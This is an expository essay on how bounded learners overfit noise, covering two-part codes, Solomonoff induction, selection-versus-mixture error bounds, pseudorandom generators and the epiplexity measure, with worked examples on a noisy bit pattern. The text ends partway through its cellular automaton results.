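# Overfitting to noise when a learner models a system more complex than itself

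## Hypotheses, code lengths and noise

Overfitting is fitting observed data so closely that predictions of new data get worse. It happens because data usually mix regularities that will recur with accidents that will not, and a learner that cannot tell them apart fits both. A learner is anything that takes in data, forms an account of the process behind them and predicts from it, such as a person, a statistical procedure or a machine-learning system. Every real learner is a *bounded learner*, with limited data, memory and computing time, and a limited set of accounts it can represent. Often the system it studies is more complex than any of those accounts, and then even lawful behaviour may look like accident.

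The standard illustration is fitting a curve to n points that come from a parabola plus small measurement errors. No parabola will pass through all of them, but a polynomial of degree n − 1 can. *Hypothesis Identification by Minimum Description Length* points out that this polynomial probably has no predictive value. The usual check, described in Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, is to draw a second sample from the same source. The curve that fitted the first sample perfectly typically lies far from the new points.

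Counting parameters does not eliminate the risk of overfitting. Grünwald reports an experiment in which Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt generated many samples of four points from Fechner's law, a formula relating the physical strength of a stimulus to its perceived strength. They fitted both Fechner's law and a rival, Stevens's law, to each sample. Each law has two free parameters. Stevens's law fitted better in 67% of the trials, even though Fechner's law had generated all the data, because Stevens's law can fit a wider range of patterns.

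### Programs and probability distributions

To find out how much of a hypothesis reflects noise, one first needs a way to measure the hypothesis. One measure, used in both statistics and the theory of computation, is *description length*, the number of bits needed to write something down in a fixed code.

A *hypothesis* is either a program that prints the data or a probability distribution over all possible data strings. In both cases it is a single candidate, such as the polynomial 5x² + 4x + 3. Statisticians use the word "model" for the whole family, such as all parabolas. The two forms of hypothesis are closely related, since a program can also compute a distribution. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses programs that can both return the probability of a given string and use random bits to draw a sample.

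For a string on its own, the natural measure is its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs it:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

Here U is a universal machine, which can run any program. A 10,000-bit string that repeats 0001 has a very small K because a short loop prints it. The shortest program that prints the results of 10,000 fair coin tosses almost certainly contains the whole string and a command to print it.

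For any two universal machines, the complexities of a string differ by at most a constant C that depends on the machines and not on the string. The constant is negligible for long strings but may not be for short ones. Grünwald warns that with small samples the choice of hypothesis can depend on arbitrary details of a programming language's syntax. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, are less concerned. They grant that for any string, however complex, somebody could build a machine on which its complexity is 1, but they regard such machines as pathological and assume a "natural" one, while conceding that nobody has a rigorous definition of natural. Grünwald's warning seems the safer guide when the hypotheses are only tens of bits long. Every machine also has a practical limit, because no program can find the shortest program for every string.

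### Why an event of probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits

A code for data must let the reader tell where one codeword ends and the next begins. A *prefix code* does this by ensuring that no codeword is the beginning of another. For example, the symbols a, b and c can have the codewords 0, 10 and 11. Once 0 stands for a, no other codeword can begin with 0, which rules out half of all possible binary strings. A codeword of length 2 rules out a quarter of them, and in general a codeword of length L rules out a share of 2^−L. These shares cannot add up to more than 1, a rule called the Kraft inequality. Conversely, a prefix code exists for any whole-number lengths whose shares add up to at most 1.

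So a code divides a budget of 1 among the possible events, and so does a probability distribution. If an event of probability p gets a share of p, its codeword has length L with 2^−L = p, so L = log₂(1/p). An event of probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. This division gives the shortest average length when the events occur with those probabilities. The formula usually gives fractions of a bit, but rounding adds at most one bit in total if a long sequence is encoded as a whole. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses this correspondence between code lengths and probabilities to turn a measure of complexity into a prior probability.

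There are 2^n strings of n bits and far fewer short descriptions, so at most a fraction 2^−k of the strings can be shortened by more than k bits. For fair coin tosses, the chance of saving more than 20 bits is below one in a million, so a saving that large is strong evidence of a pattern in the data. This holds only if the code is fixed before the data arrive, because afterwards anyone can assign the codeword 1 to whatever string occurred.

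### A noisy pattern

For example, a bit pattern repeated forever might need a program of about 60 bits on a fixed machine. A source outputs this repeated pattern but flips each output bit independently with probability 0.1. The learner sees only the noisy output.

Someone who knows the pattern and the flip rate can predict each bit with 90% confidence. An unflipped bit then costs log₂(1/0.9), about 0.152 bits, and a flipped one log₂(1/0.1), about 3.32 bits. The average is

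0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.32 ≈ 0.469 bits per symbol.

This is the *entropy* of the flips, the smallest average number of bits needed to encode them. Shannon (1948) introduced the concept in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. If the flips are inherently random, no hypothesis, however long, can be used to encode the source's future output in fewer bits on average.

That proviso affects what "noise" means. Traditionally, noise is randomness in the true source. Grünwald describes a different view, from the statistician Jorma Rissanen, in which noise is the number of bits the data still require after we choose a set of hypotheses. We can't then rule out that another set would compress the same data well. This definition is more useful for a bounded learner, so *noise* will mean the part of the data that a given learner cannot predict, whether or not that part follows a law.

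A wrong distribution costs more than the entropy. If the data follow P and the learner predicts with Q, the average extra cost is the *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler):

D(P‖Q) = average under P of log₂( P(x) / Q(x) )

It is zero when Q equals P and positive otherwise. Four hypotheses about the noisy pattern give these averages, leaving out the few bits that it takes to state a flip rate:

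| Hypothesis | Bits to state it | Bits per symbol | KL divergence per symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin, no pattern | almost none | 1 | 0.531 |
| Pattern, flips at rate 0.1 | about 60 | 0.469 | 0 |
| Pattern, flips at rate 0.01 | about 60 | 0.677 | 0.208 |
| Pattern, no flips | about 60 | infinite | infinite |

The distribution in the bottom row rules out flips, so it assigns probability zero to any data containing one, and no finite code length is enough to encode that data. A learner that allows no flips must then drop the hypothesis or add a list of exceptions to it.

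### Bayes' rule in bits

So far there are two costs, the bits that state a hypothesis and the bits that the data still need once it is known. Bayes' rule shows why one should add them. Let H be a hypothesis in the form of a probability distribution, L(H) the length of a program that computes it, and D the data. The rule is

P(H|D) = P(D|H) · P(H) / P(D),

where P(H) is the *prior* probability of the hypothesis, before any data, and P(H|D) its *posterior* probability, after them. Vitányi and Li (2008), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, take the negative logarithm of both sides:

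log₂ 1/P(H|D) = log₂ 1/P(H) + log₂ 1/P(D|H) − log₂ 1/P(D)

The last term is the same for every hypothesis and cannot affect the choice among them. Now set the prior to 2^−L(H), so that each additional bit of length halves a hypothesis's starting probability. (If these priors add up to less than 1, rescaling them shifts every total by the same amount.) The first term on the right becomes L(H), and the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability is the one that minimises

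L(H) + log₂(1/P(D|H)).

This sum is the length of a *two-part code*, a message that states a hypothesis and then encodes the data using it. An extra bit in the hypothesis makes the whole message longer unless it at least doubles the probability of the data. Choosing the hypothesis that minimizes this sum is the original form of the minimum description length principle. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) presents the principle in its current, more general form.

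In the noisy pattern, encoding n symbols takes about n bits under the fair-coin hypothesis and about 60 + 0.469n bits under the true hypothesis. The two code lengths are equal near n = 113. Before that point, the fair coin is usually the more probable hypothesis, although it is false. At 200 symbols, the code length under the true hypothesis is about 46 bits shorter on average, which corresponds to posterior odds of roughly 2^46 to one in its favor.

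The first term, L(H), limits overfitting. Grünwald considers a learner that picks the best-fitting Markov chain, a source in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of preceding ones, with no limit on that number. The learner ends up with a chain whose memory spans the entire sample and which gives the sample probability 1. Encoding the data with this chain then takes zero bits, so the whole code length is in L(H), which a learner that considers only fit ignores.

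The second term is the code length of the data *under the hypothesis*, which can be far greater than the data's Kolmogorov complexity. If a coin lands heads 1,000 times in a row, encoding the result under the fair-coin hypothesis still takes 1,000 bits, while a program that prints it takes about 17 bits plus a constant. Vitányi and Li show that one may replace the probabilities with shortest program lengths only when the data look random relative to the hypothesis.

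The most probable hypothesis also doesn't always predict best. Vitányi and Li give the example of a coin whose chance of heads is 1/3 with probability 2/3, and 2/3 with probability 1/3. The most probable hypothesis gives heads a probability of 1/3. *Mixture prediction*, which averages over all hypotheses by their posterior probabilities, gives 4/9, which is correct given what the learner knows. The distinction matters later because extra length in the most probable hypothesis may not carry over to the mixture.

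### Four limits on a learner

A bounded learner can run short of data, memory or computing time, and more observations fix only a shortage of data. A learner that has seen only 80 symbols of the noisy pattern would usually do better to treat the source as a fair coin. A learner whose memory holds only 40 bits of program can never store the pattern, however many symbols it sees. With limited computing time, the 60-bit program may take too long to run, or the learner may never find it among the about 10^18 strings of that length. Finzi and colleagues account for running time in their definition by admitting only programs that finish within a set number of steps, and they note that one could limit memory or the class of functions in the same way.

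A set of hypotheses is *misspecified* when it does not contain the process that produced the data. For the noisy pattern, a learner that considers only coins of fixed bias, including the fair coin, has a misspecified set. If the pattern contains as many ones as zeros, the learner will settle on the fair coin and lose 0.531 bits per symbol however much data it sees. It settles on the member of its set with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, which may predict poorly or very well. Grünwald mentions spam filters and speech recognisers that worked well even though nobody believed their assumptions. He also describes fitting polynomials to an exponential curve. No polynomial equals the exponential, but on a bounded interval polynomials of higher degree can come as close to it as one likes. The regular structure that the best available hypothesis misses is called *deterministic noise*.

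### When is a hypothesis too long?

Together, these limits suggest that a bounded learner's most probable hypothesis is longer than prediction requires. *Excess length* means the bits in a hypothesis that do not improve its predictions of new data. Whether the additional bits are excess depends on what they do, and there are three cases.

A program that must print 1,000 observed symbols of the noisy pattern exactly needs about 469 bits on top of its 60, to record which symbols were flipped. Those extra bits need not make predictions worse, at least for a learner that averages over programs. Rathmanner and Hutter report that a mixture over all deterministic programs, weighted by length, agrees up to a constant factor with a mixture over probability distributions.

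If the learner mistakes a single flip for part of the pattern, it assigns 90% probability to the wrong value at that position in every later repetition. The average code length there rises from 0.469 to about 3.0 bits. The polynomial of degree n − 1 similarly fails because it carries old measurement errors into new predictions.

A learner can also need a model that is longer than the rules of the system it describes. Finzi and colleagues give the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules. An observer with unlimited computing time needs only the rules and the starting position. An observer that cannot run the full simulation does better to learn what kinds of objects emerge on the grid and how they move and collide. That description is longer than the rules, but this observer needs the extra length to make predictions.

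## How noise lengthens a hypothesis that must reproduce the data exactly

A program that reproduces the noisy pattern exactly has to record which bits the source flipped, so this *exact program* grows as observations accumulate. A probability distribution for the same source can stay short because it only has to specify how often flips occur.

### About half a bit per symbol

A program that reproduces the data exactly can consist of the pattern, the flip rate and a compressed list of the flips. The pattern takes 60 bits, and the flip rate takes 5, enough to pick one of 32 rates including 0.1. The list takes about 0.469 bits per symbol, the entropy of the flips, or 469 bits for 1,000 symbols and 4,690 for 10,000. Excluding a fixed-length decoding routine, the whole program averages about 534 bits at 1,000 symbols and 4,755 at 10,000. At 1,000 symbols, the number of flips typically differs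 from 100 by about nine, and each additional flip adds about 3.2 bits, so the length varies by about 30 bits from sample to sample.

A program that reproduces the noisy data exactly can almost never be much shorter than one that lists the flips. There are about 2^464 ways to place 100 flips among 1,000 symbols, all equally probable, and fewer than 2^444 programs are shorter than 444 bits. Even if each of those programs printed a different noisy sample, fewer than one placement in a million would have a program that short.

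Hutter (2005), in *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity*, gives both limits in a general form. Let μ be the distribution that generates the data, K(μ) the length of the shortest program that computes it, and Km(x) the length of the shortest program whose output begins with the observed string x. Then

Km(x) ≤ K(μ) + log₂(1/μ(x)) + a constant,

and with probability at least 1 − 2^−s,

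Km(x) ≥ log₂(1/μ(x)) − s.

For the noisy pattern, log₂(1/μ(x)) grows by 0.469 bits per symbol on average. The other terms don't depend on how much data the learner collects, so the shortest program that reproduces the data exactly must grow at that rate too.

### Why the posterior hardly separates the two

Describing the distribution by its pattern and flip rate still takes about 65 bits, but a learner with that description also needs 0.469 bits per symbol to reproduce the data exactly.

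| Symbols seen | Exact program | Distribution | Data, given the distribution | Distribution plus data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 159 bits | 65 bits | 94 bits | 159 bits |
| 1,000 | 534 bits | 65 bits | 469 bits | 534 bits |
| 10,000 | 4,755 bits | 65 bits | 4,690 bits | 4,755 bits |

At 1,000 symbols, the exact program has a prior probability of 2^−534 and gives the observed data probability 1. The distribution has a prior of 2^−65 and gives the data a probability of about 2^−469. Prior times likelihood is therefore about 2^−534 for both. Fixed overhead such as the decoding routine will separate them by some number of bits that depends on the machine, but more data won't widen the gap. A learner that has to choose can add a rule that breaks ties in favour of the shorter model.

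Other hypotheses fall in between. One stores the flips among the first 500 symbols as facts and treats all later flips as chance. Stating it takes about 300 bits, and encoding the rest of the data takes about 234. A few more bits mark where the list stops.

A proof in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) shows that the chance of a given hypothesis ever scoring as well as the true distribution is at most the hypothesis's prior divided by the true distribution's prior. For an exact program written before the data arrive, with its own list of the flips among 1,000 symbols, that chance is at most about 2^−469. But there are about 2^469 such lists, and a program full of noise can do well because the learner picks the list that fits after seeing the data.

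### Solomonoff induction as two mixtures

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a method that avoids the choice by using all programs at once. *Solomonoff induction* assumes a universal machine that reads its program from a one-way tape and writes its output on another. If fair coin tosses fill the program tape, the probability that the output begins with x is

M(x) = the sum of 2^−length(p) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

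Solomonoff (2003), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, prevents double counting by including only programs that need their last bit to print all of x. The predicted probability that the next symbol is a 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1. Some programs print x and then run forever without printing anything more, so M(x0) and M(x1) add up to less than M(x). Solomonoff therefore rescales the predictions to add up to 1. No computer can carry out the full sum, so M serves as a standard for what a learner with unlimited computing power could achieve.

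Every hypothesis in this sum is a deterministic program that reproduces the data exactly. The second version of the method averages over probability distributions:

ξ(x) = the sum of 2^−K(ν) · ν(x) over all distributions ν in a very large class.

The class contains every distribution that a program can compute, and also some whose probabilities add up to less than 1 because some programs stop printing. *Universal Learning Theory* (2011) points out that adding all the probabilistic hypotheses gains nothing over the deterministic ones alone, since ξ and M agree within a constant factor.

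Suppose a short program q copies the rest of its tape to the output. The program that prints a particular n-bit string this way is q followed by that string, so it is length(q) + n bits long and has weight 2^−length(q) · 2^−n. A fair-coin hypothesis with prior 2^−length(q) contributes the same amount to a mixture of distributions, because a fair coin gives each n-bit string a probability of 2^−n. A single distribution in that mixture therefore corresponds to a whole family of programs in the mixture of programs, all beginning with q.

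For the noisy pattern, the shared beginning is about 65 bits plus the decoding routine, and the machine reads the rest of the tape as a compressed list of flips. If the rest of the tape is random, the decoded flips occur at a rate of 0.1. Converting a deterministic program into a distribution is simpler, because any such program can be treated as a distribution that puts all its probability on one output.

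*(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) defines a universal mixture more loosely, allowing any positive weights that sum to at most 1 and that a program can approximate from below. *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015) reports that, under this definition, every M equals some universal mixture, and every universal mixture equals the M of some universal machine. The two versions can then give identical predictions, even though the individual hypotheses differ in length by hundreds or thousands of bits.

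### Does the shortest hypothesis keep growing?

Commenters on the forum LessWrong argued over this in 2014 under *More and Less than Solomonoff Induction*, a post about induction with limited resources. It objects that if one restricts Solomonoff induction to programs a real computer can check, the predictions still come only from hypotheses that reproduce all the data exactly, and with a lot of data it is too hard to find even one.

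In the comments, someone asked how to model a world that seems to contain random number generators. The answer was that Solomonoff induction can handle that. A critic agreed but added that the shortest working hypothesis "keeps growing in length", which is very bad for anyone who wants to compute something similar in practice. Another commenter replied that this depends on what counts as a hypothesis. A deterministic program will keep growing when it receives random bits, but the length of a computable distribution may well stay bounded.

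The critic had two further objections. First, Solomonoff induction as usually defined matches the output of programs to the data, and no clear line separates the "data" bits from the "code" bits in such a program. Second, even if the method is rewritten with distributions, the long program that gives the observations probability 1 still competes with a shorter one that gives them a probability of about 2^−L, where L is the difference in length. The defender of distributions accepted this second point, calling it an "inconvenient competition", and suggested a prior that falls faster than 2^−length, but the critic saw other problems with such a prior.

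The defender is right that growth in hypothesis length isn't inherent to Solomonoff induction, since a mixture in which the true hypothesis has 65 bits gives the same predictions. The critic is right that, at 10,000 symbols, a learner searching for a single exact program would have to find and store 4,755 bits, about 4,690 of which don't help predict symbol 10,001. The critic is also right that the usual prior doesn't reliably pick out the short hypothesis, as the equal totals in the table show.

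The critic supplied most of the reconciliation by proposing that a hypothesis in physics corresponds to a beginning shared by many programs rather than to a single program. Quantum mechanics would be a beginning that converts the random bits after it into observations with the right probabilities. This is the same construction as the program q above, and it gives "code" and "data" a workable meaning, because the code is the part that all the programs share.

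### Why the mixture still predicts well

After 1,000 symbols of the noisy pattern, the remaining programs all reproduce the data so far but differ in how they continue. Those that begin with the 65-bit description of the pattern and the flip rate have a combined weight of about 2^−534. The machine has not yet read the rest of the tape, and 90% of the possible tapes, by weight, leave the next symbol unflipped. These programs therefore give an unflipped symbol a probability of 0.9 × 2^−534 divided by 2^−534, or 0.9. The 469 bits of stored noise reduce both weights by the same factor, so they don't affect the prediction. In the LessWrong thread, a commenter made the same point about coin tosses: among the programs that start by printing the observed string, equal numbers go on to print a 0 and a 1.

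Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the mixture's total error is limited. The argument starts from the inequality

M(x) ≥ 2^−K(μ) · μ(x),

which *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* states for every distribution in the class. It follows that encoding any amount of data with M takes at most K(μ) bits more than encoding it with the true distribution μ. This extra length is, on average, the sum of the KL divergences at the individual symbols. The squared difference between two sets of probabilities is never larger than their KL divergence in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), so the expected total squared error over an infinite sequence is at most K(μ) · ln 2, up to a constant that depends on the machine.

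This is about 45 for the noisy pattern. Solomonoff's own version counts only the error in the probability of a 1, which halves the figure to 22.5. We can then expect that probability to be wrong by more than 0.1 at no more than about 2,250 symbols (22.5/0.1²).

The theorem limits the sum of the errors but not when they occur. Poland and Hutter point out that the errors need not decrease steadily and that one can still occur late, so Solomonoff's conclusion that the individual errors must fall faster than 1/n doesn't follow.

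The bound also settles a dispute in the LessWrong thread. One participant suspected that a learner repeatedly offered a bet on a fair coin, winning 1 point on heads and losing 1.000001 on tails, would accept infinitely often. To accept, the learner must put the probability of heads above about 0.50000025. If the fair-coin hypothesis takes 10 bits, the expected number of such mistakes is at most about 5.5 × 10^13, which is enormous but finite. The suspicion would be reasonable only if the bets came ever closer to fair odds.

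### Predicting with one exact program

A learner that predicts by running only the shortest exact program past the end of the data has nothing to cancel the stored noise. If the program returns to the bare pattern after its last stored flip, it will be right nine times in ten, but it gives each prediction a probability of 1 instead of 0.9. The program is wrong at the next flip, and the learner must then find a program that records that flip too. This will happen about 100 times in the next 1,000 symbols. With coin tosses, which have no pattern, the program's next symbol is right only half the time.

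Hutter studies a more careful predictor, which finds the shortest program for each possible continuation and compares their lengths. Each extra bit halves a continuation's weight. This predictor's probabilities can differ permanently from those of the full mixture, even though for random data the shortest program accounts for at least a fixed share of M(x), however long x becomes. Program lengths are whole numbers, so the odds of a 1 against a 0 are always a power of two, and the only probabilities of one half or more that the predictor can give are 1/2, 2/3, 4/5, 8/9, 16/17 and so on. It can never give the noisy pattern's 0.9, although 8/9 is close. If the true probability of a 1 is 5/12, the prediction is off by at least 1/12 at every step.

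In another of Hutter's examples, the error is larger. He constructs a universal machine on which, with high probability, a string of coin tosses that ends in 1 needs a program one bit longer than the same string ending in 0. The predictor then keeps giving 0 a probability of 2/3, although the coin is fair. If the loss is 1 for wrongly guessing 0 and 2/3 for wrongly guessing 1, the best policy is always to guess 1, with an average loss of 1/3. The predictor guesses 0 and loses 1/2 on average. Hutter does not claim that such failures occur with real data, and he thinks mild extra assumptions might rule them out. Unlike the limit to powers of two, this example depends on a contrived machine.

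### Bounds for one selected distribution

The outlook is better if the learner selects a single distribution. Poland and Hutter consider a countable set of hypotheses, each with a prior weight w. After every symbol the learner selects the most probable hypothesis. It can simply predict with that hypothesis, which they call static prediction. Or it can make a separate selection for each possible next symbol and compare the results, which they call dynamic prediction. If the set contains the true distribution and that distribution has weight w, the expected total squared error has these limits:

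| Method | Limit on the total squared error | Value for w = 2^−65 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | ln(1/w) | about 45 |
| Dynamic selection | 8/w | about 3 × 10^20 |
| Static selection | 21/w | about 8 × 10^20 |

All three bounds on the total squared error are finite, so the predictions converge to the true probabilities, however the symbols depend on one another. But the bound grows exponentially with the hypothesis's length when the learner selects one hypothesis, and only in proportion to that length when it uses the mixture. Since the squared error at one symbol is at most 2, the bound for static selection rules out nothing until the learner has seen about 4 × 10^20 symbols.

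These guarantees for selection require the set to contain the true distribution. A set of exact programs does not contain a random source, so the guarantees do not apply to a learner that chooses among exact programs. The mixture of exact programs keeps its guarantee because the programs together take the place of the missing distribution.

A better proof could not lower the exponential limit in general, as Poland and Hutter show with a set of N equally weighted hypotheses. The true hypothesis predicts ones forever. Each of the others predicts a run of ones, of a different length from 0 to N − 2, and then zeros forever. At every step up to N − 1, exactly one surviving hypothesis predicts that the next symbol is a 0. Dynamic selection compares the best hypothesis for 0 with the best for 1, finds equal weights, and (after rescaling) gives each symbol a probability of 1/2. With N = 1,024, its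 total squared error is about 512. The mixture counts how many hypotheses predict each symbol, so it starts with a probability of 1/1,024 for a 0, and its total squared error is about 1.3.

The exponential growth can occur even when every hypothesis is a coin of fixed bias. Poland and Hutter assume the true coin is fair and add N alternatives whose biases approach 1/2, each half as far away as the one before. With equal weights, the total squared error of static selection is at least (N − 4)/84, whereas the upper bound for the mixture grows only with the logarithm of N. They consider this case tolerable in practice because the error is spread thinly over a very long time. *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences* also bounds the error at a single step. For a coin whose bias takes 10 bits to state, the expected squared error after 10,000 tosses is at most about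 0.007. According to *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences*, a slightly heavier penalty on complexity also gives strong bounds of this kind.

Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008), in *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models*, warn against treating the exponential limit as a forecast, because the selected hypothesis has a much smaller error in many important cases. They also describe a compromise in which the learner draws one hypothesis at random from the posterior. If the prior gives little total weight to very long hypotheses, the limit on the error is then roughly the square of ln(1/w), far below 1/w.

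Squared error does not reveal one danger of selection. Suppose the learner considers only a fair coin and a coin that always gives 0, with equal priors, and the coin is in fact fair. If the first toss gives 0, the always-0 hypothesis becomes twice as probable as the fair one. Static selection then adopts it and assigns zero probability to a 1, which a fair coin gives half the time. The expected KL divergence is therefore infinite, as in the case of the pattern with no flips. The mixture assigns a 1 a probability of 1/6 and can recover when one occurs.

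Poland and Hutter also give a condition under which the claim that a distribution's length "might well stay bounded" is correct for the hypothesis the learner selects. The symbols must be independent under every hypothesis, and each hypothesis's nonzero probabilities must have a positive lower bound. If the true distribution is also in the set, the selected hypothesis almost surely stops changing eventually. The noisy pattern meets this condition, as do the in-between hypotheses that store some early flips and treat the rest as chance. A learner choosing among these will eventually keep one hypothesis of fixed length. That hypothesis may still contain a few early flips, if they happened to have a short description, but its predictions from then on are those of the true distribution.

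## Why a lawful system can look random to a learner with little computing time

The flips in the noisy pattern were random, so no learner could have predicted them. Suppose instead that a short program generates the flips. It stretches a random 128-bit string, its *seed*, into a much longer string and uses that to flip about one bit in ten. Every symbol now follows from a law. A program made of the pattern, the flip rate, the seed and the stretching routine would reproduce 10,000 symbols and correctly predict every later one. It would take 193 bits plus the length of the routine, whereas the program that lists the flips takes 4,755 bits.

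A learner that knows the routine and has unlimited computing time could find the seed by trying all 2^128 possibilities. About 400 symbols would usually be enough to rule out every seed but the right one. Unless the routine has a weakness, the flips are effectively random to a learner that cannot search through some 3 × 10^38 seeds, even if it sees 400 million symbols.

### Pseudorandom generators

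A *pseudorandom generator* is a fast function G that stretches a seed of k bits into n bits so that no fast test can tell the result from coin tosses. "Fast" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length (polynomial time). The *advantage* of a test, written ε, is the difference between how often it accepts the generator's output and how often it accepts truly random bits. For a pseudorandom generator, the advantage of every fast test must shrink faster than 1/k^c for every c as k grows. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that a generator meets this condition exactly when no fast predictor can guess the next bit of its output noticeably more than half the time.

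JAX, a library for numerical computing, produces its random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. Nobody has proved that true pseudorandom generators exist, but they do if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Modern cryptography also depends on the assumption that one-way functions exist.

### Time-bounded entropy and epiplexity

Shannon entropy and Kolmogorov complexity both miss this kind of randomness. A million bits stretched from a 128-bit seed have a Shannon entropy of at most 128 bits, and each such string has a short program that prints it quickly. Finzi and colleagues therefore define information relative to a time limit T. Let X be a source of n-bit data sets. Among all programs that can compute probabilities and draw samples within T(n) steps, let P* be the one that minimises

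|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length and E is the average over the data that the source could produce. If several programs tie, the shortest wins. The two parts of the minimum get separate names:

- *epiplexity*, S = |P*|, the length of the best model
- *time-bounded entropy*, H = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], the bits that the data still need on average once that model is available

This definition is the two-part code with a time limit, and it averages over samples instead of using only the one the learner saw. The next sample will have different flips, so storing a list of the flips in one sample does not help. The definition therefore excludes the stored noise that made the exact programs so long.

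A string of n coin tosses has a time-bounded entropy of about n bits and an epiplexity of no more than a small constant. For a source that prints 0101… or 1010… with equal probability, both quantities are small constants. For any source of n-bit strings, entropy and epiplexity add up to at most n plus a constant, because a learner can always use the uniform distribution as its model. More computing time never raises this sum, but it may raise or lower the epiplexity.

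### Why the learner should store none of the detail

For a pseudorandom generator whose advantage is at most ε, Finzi and colleagues prove (as their Theorem 9) that every polynomial-time learner faces

n − 2 − nε < H ≤ n + c and S ≤ c + nε,

where c is a constant. If n is 1,000,000 and ε is one in a billion, nε is 0.001. The learner still needs practically the full million bits to encode the data, and its best model is about as short as the one for coin tosses.

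The proof uses a good model to test whether a string came from the generator or from coin tosses. Suppose a fast model P encodes some n-bit strings in at most n − t bits, saving at least t bits on each. There are at most 2^(n−t) such strings, because their probabilities under P can't add up to more than 1, so a random string is among them with probability at most 2^−t. For the generator's output, the probability is at most 2^−t + ε, since otherwise P would give a fast test that tells the generator from coin tosses. Adding up these bounds for t = 1 to n shows that the average saving on the generator's output is at most 1 + nε bits.

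A fast learner can shorten the encoding of the output by only about one bit in total, so a much longer model would make the total description longer. Storing 1,000 bits of apparent regularities, for example, would add about 999 bits. The same reasoning applies to the noisy pattern with generated flips. A fast learner that encoded the flips in noticeably less than 0.469 bits per symbol would have broken the generator, so the learner's best hypothesis is still the 65-bit distribution that treats flips as chance.

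The theorem depends on the seed being random. If the source always used one fixed seed, P* could contain that seed, run quickly and predict all of the source's output, because the time limit in the definition applies to running a program and not to finding it. Averaging over seeds reasonably represents a learner that does not know which seed the source used. But the definition alone does not explain why that learner fails to find a fast program that exists.

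### Chaos

The Lorenz system consists of three short equations and is a standard example of chaos, in which nearly identical starting states soon lead to very different paths. The gap between two such paths grows by a factor of about 2.7 in each *Lyapunov time*, so a learner loses about 1.44 bits of information about the state in that time. A learner that knows the starting state to ten binary places has lost all ten after about seven Lyapunov times.

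Finzi and colleagues trained a language model to predict the first ten bits of the Lorenz system's state after 30 Lyapunov times from a starting state given to ten bits. They also trained it to model the later state without seeing the start. The model did almost equally well in both cases, so the starting state was practically useless to it. But it still learned something about the system's long-run behavior. The system visits some regions far more often than others, in the shape of a butterfly, and samples from the model reproduced that shape fairly well. The learner does best to model the distribution of states without trying to predict the path, just as it learns only the flip rate in the noisy pattern.

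Prediction here is limited by how precisely the learner knows the starting state, as well as by computing time. A learner that knows the start to only ten places can't recover the missing digits, however long it computes. If it knows the start exactly, it needs about 43 more bits of precision to predict 30 Lyapunov times ahead, which an ordinary numerical simulation can supply. So the experiment shows that the system looks random to a fairly weak predictor. A good simulation would predict further ahead before failing.

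### When the best hypothesis is longer than the law

Finzi and colleagues note that the butterfly shape of the Lorenz attractor may take more bits to describe than the equations do, because the shape is not obvious from the equations without a lot of simulation. A learner that cannot run the simulation may therefore need the longer description, as in the Game of Life.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) is an informal survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about. In its account, an agent smaller than its world might know the true physics and the starting conditions and still be able to infer their consequences only very roughly. This also makes Bayes' rule hard to apply, because the rule requires the probability of the data if a physical law is true. A learner that cannot compute this probability cannot count the law's correct predictions as evidence for it. According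 to the survey, such an agent needs high-level models of things like tables and chairs.

Chess is another example. Its rules fit in a few hundred bytes, and a short program could play perfectly by searching every line of play to its end, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the size of the board. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, instead uses a network with tens of millions of parameters. That count overstates how much it learned, though, because writing out the weights of a large network can take far more bits than describing the training that produced them.

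### Measuring structure from a learning curve

To avoid this, Finzi and colleagues estimate how much information a network takes in during training. They feed it fresh data and record its *loss*, the number of bits it needs to encode each new batch before training on it. Their simpler estimate of epiplexity is

|P*| ≈ the sum over all training steps of (loss at that step − final loss),

which is the area between the loss curve and its final level. On coin tosses the loss never falls, so the area is zero. On a simple pattern it falls at once and the area is small. A large area requires a loss that keeps falling for a long time. The final loss, scaled up to the size of the data set, gives the time-bounded entropy. Since the network encodes each batch before training on it, memorising the noise in earlier batches does not lower the curve.

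Their more rigorous method, *requential coding*, trains a second network (the student) on artificial data drawn from the first (the teacher). At each step, specifying the artificial data takes roughly as many bits as the KL divergence between the teacher's predictions and the student's. Added up over all steps, these bits give the length of an actual code, from which a decoder can rebuild the student by repeating its training. Some noise can still enter through the teacher, and the researchers found that averaging the teacher's weights over recent steps shortened the code.

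In the experiments, the time limit in both methods covers training as well as prediction, whereas the formal definition does not count the time the learner takes to find its hypothesis.

### Three laws of eight bits

An *elementary cellular automaton* is a row of cells that are each on or off. A cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. These three states have eight possible combinations, so eight bits specify the law, and there are 256 possible laws.

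Finzi and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to take a row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later. They scored the results for 100 million tokens, the units that make up the data.

| Rule | Behaviour | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | periodic | low | low |
| 30 | chaotic | about the maximum | almost none |
| 54 | complex but partly predictable | medium | high |

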